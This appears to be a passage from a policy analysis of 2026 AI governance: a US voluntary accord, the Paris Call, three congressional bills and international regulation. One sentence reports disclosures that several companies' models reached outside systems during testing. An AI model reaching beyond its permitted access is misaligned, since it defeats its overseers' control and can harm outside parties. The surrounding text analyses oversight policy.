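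| Role of the board | None | An independent committee receives reports |
| Expected next step | Regulation | Possible regulation at some later time |
| Penalty | None | None |

The accord is more specific than the 2023 text about who checks whom, and recent accidents evidently influenced its wording. Mascellino links the clause on unauthorised access to disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached outside systems during testing. The accord is weaker on what should follow voluntary commitments, because the companies no longer say their promises will last until regulation replaces them.

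The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the White House announced some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets out:

- By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review its compliance.

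More than three years passed between the first promise of outside oversight and a date for hiring an auditor, and the auditors still have no deadline for finishing. The "minimum" standards are each company's own, so an auditor could confirm that a company met them without finding that its models were safe. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has a similar limitation.

The accord's timing fits the decoy theory better than most of the earlier cases. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within days. Trump, who opposes such legislation, signed the accord less than three weeks later. He called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). *White House unveils 'super intelligence'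 executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice-president used the occasion to promote working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

The timing could also be innocent, since the same incidents that prompted the bill would have given the White House and the companies a reason to act. Duball reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the accord as "a start". If Trump meant to take the pressure off Congress, he hasn't succeeded so far, because stronger bills appeared within ten weeks.

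### The Paris Call

The Paris Call followed on 9 November, without the United States or China. According to Stanciuc, six countries signed it, including France and Canada, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents.

Neither the Seoul commitments nor the Paris Call sets a common limit on risk. Unlike the Paris Call, the Seoul commitments had a deadline, and companies had to set their own thresholds. The Seoul companies also agreed to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". In two and a half years, international negotiators have barely strengthened that wording, while California has passed a law and the EU has gained the power to impose fines. The alerts could still be useful, because a government that hears early about another country's accident has more time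 to respond.

### Three proposals in Congress

In early December 2026 members of Congress had three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

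| | Main sponsors | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for harm their models do to others without being told to, and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

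The power to limit the growth of capabilities comes closer than anything else in these texts to the cap that treaty campaigners want. It would also go well beyond what companies promised at Seoul, where each kept the right to decide what was too dangerous.

The proposals became stricter between June and December. In June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July both sponsored the original FRONTIER Act, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes as requiring risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, partly to avoid a patchwork of state rules. By December the main proposals left stronger state laws in place and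 added a power to block models.

But none of them is close to passing. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 must start again in the next one. The president could also veto a bill.

### Where the words and the will came from

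Later AI rules and proposals take many of their terms from earlier voluntary work. In Seoul, companies promised a "safety framework", the European code calls for a "Safety and Security Framework", and SB 53 requires a "frontier AI framework". Trahan wants the largest companies to publish and comply with "safety and security frameworks", according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*. The FRONTIER Act's audits and incident reports also have voluntary predecessors. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI argues that the United States already has many building blocks of a frontier safety framework, including the White House commitments.

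The similar wording is good evidence of borrowing, but it doesn't show that legislators needed the earlier texts. They might well have thought of audits without them, since banks and airlines have been audited for decades. The strictest powers in the new bills didn't come from company pledges, because no company had volunteered to wait for a government's approval before releasing a model. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law, and that practice began with the alarm over Mythos.

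The federal record suggests that the political will to act came mostly from AI's growing capabilities. The US government had voluntary commitments from 2023 onwards, yet it abandoned Biden's order in 2025 and returned to testing only after models had become alarmingly good at hacking. In a letter to Senate leaders, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and allied organisations cited that summer's accidents and whistleblower accounts as reasons to act. They acknowledged progress on voluntary transparency but argued that it would continue to fall short without binding federal standards.

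California is the exception because it passed SB 53 before the alarm of 2026, which shows that a law can grow out of voluntary practice without a shock. But SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. Proposals to block models gained ground in Congress only after serious incidents. Two state legislatures had already passed bans on risky releases before those incidents, but governors vetoed one and removed the other. The incidents may still give such bans enough support to become law.

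Text drafted early can go out of date, so it is useful in a crisis only if somebody keeps it current. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson considered the principles and proposals in the House AI task force's report "rendered obsolete" by technological change, and also blamed a lack of consensus. The task force had published the report less than two years earlier, in December 2024.

Companies can also supply text to weaken a law. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could forestall stronger regulation. Two stronger proposals appeared within seven weeks, so the draft did not stop legislators from asking for more. It could still become the fallback if those proposals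 fail, as California's law did for New York's governor.

### Whether law can keep up

A California law took effect in January 2026, just over 19 months after companies made voluntary commitments in Seoul in May 2024. That is fast compared with past treaties. Even the ozone protocol took effect almost four years after governments adopted its parent convention.

But AI is also developing faster than it was. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, a period that covers most of the time between Seoul and SB 53. If the estimate is right, the models would improve as much on such tasks during another 19 months of lawmaking as they would have in 38 months at the old rate. To keep up as well as SB 53 did, legislators would have to finish in less than ten months. If a treaty matched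 the ozone pace, the models would meanwhile make as much progress as in seven and a half years at the old rate.

METR had access to internal data and thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with research. But the estimate covers one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Danger may also grow faster or more slowly than performance on well-specified tasks, and a model might cross a dangerous threshold suddenly after years of harmless improvement.

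Delays after a law passes also matter. Most of the draft SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after passage, which would be mid-2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. At METR's estimated pace, AI would progress as much on well-specified tasks in those 18 months alone as it did in three years at the old rate. Companies would need time to prepare for inspections, but the law could start with the powers that need the least preparation, such as blocking a model that has already failed a test.

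### From national laws to an international duty

Where voluntary AI commitments have become binding so far, it has almost always been through domestic or regional rules. As of March 2026, no signatory had ratified the one international treaty on AI, and the international declarations of 2026 contain no duties a government could be penalised for breaking.

National laws can lead to international ones, as the American restrictions on CFCs did. An American AI law could have the same effect, but only if it burdened American developers. Publishing a framework takes little effort, so SB 53 gives them little reason to demand that China impose the same duty. A limit on how fast capabilities may grow would be a heavy burden, and they would strongly want Chinese developers to face it too. They could also lobby Congress to repeal the law, which would be easier than persuading China to adopt one.

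The EU's AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU market, so the EU can influence them without a treaty. This could spread European duties to American and Chinese products. But the Act exempts military and national security systems, as well as models that developers use only for research before putting anything on the market. A company could therefore comply fully in Europe while keeping its most dangerous model in a laboratory elsewhere.

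China has had binding rules on public generative AI services since August 2023. They require companies to control what their models produce and to undergo a security assessment for services that could influence public opinion. Parts of the United States also have AI laws, but those laws deal with different things. Making the two countries' laws compatible would save companies some work, but it would not give either country a limit it could ask the other to match.

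National oversight could eventually make an international agreement easier to check. A regulator with evaluators inside American companies would know far more about what those companies were building than any foreign government does now. Beijing would still have to trust that regulator's reports or send its own inspectors. American policy may be making verification harder. Conner points out that the federal framework is unpublished, so it isn't clear whether participating companies may share their models with other governments. If they aren't allowed to, the international testing network could lose access to the American models it would most need to examine.
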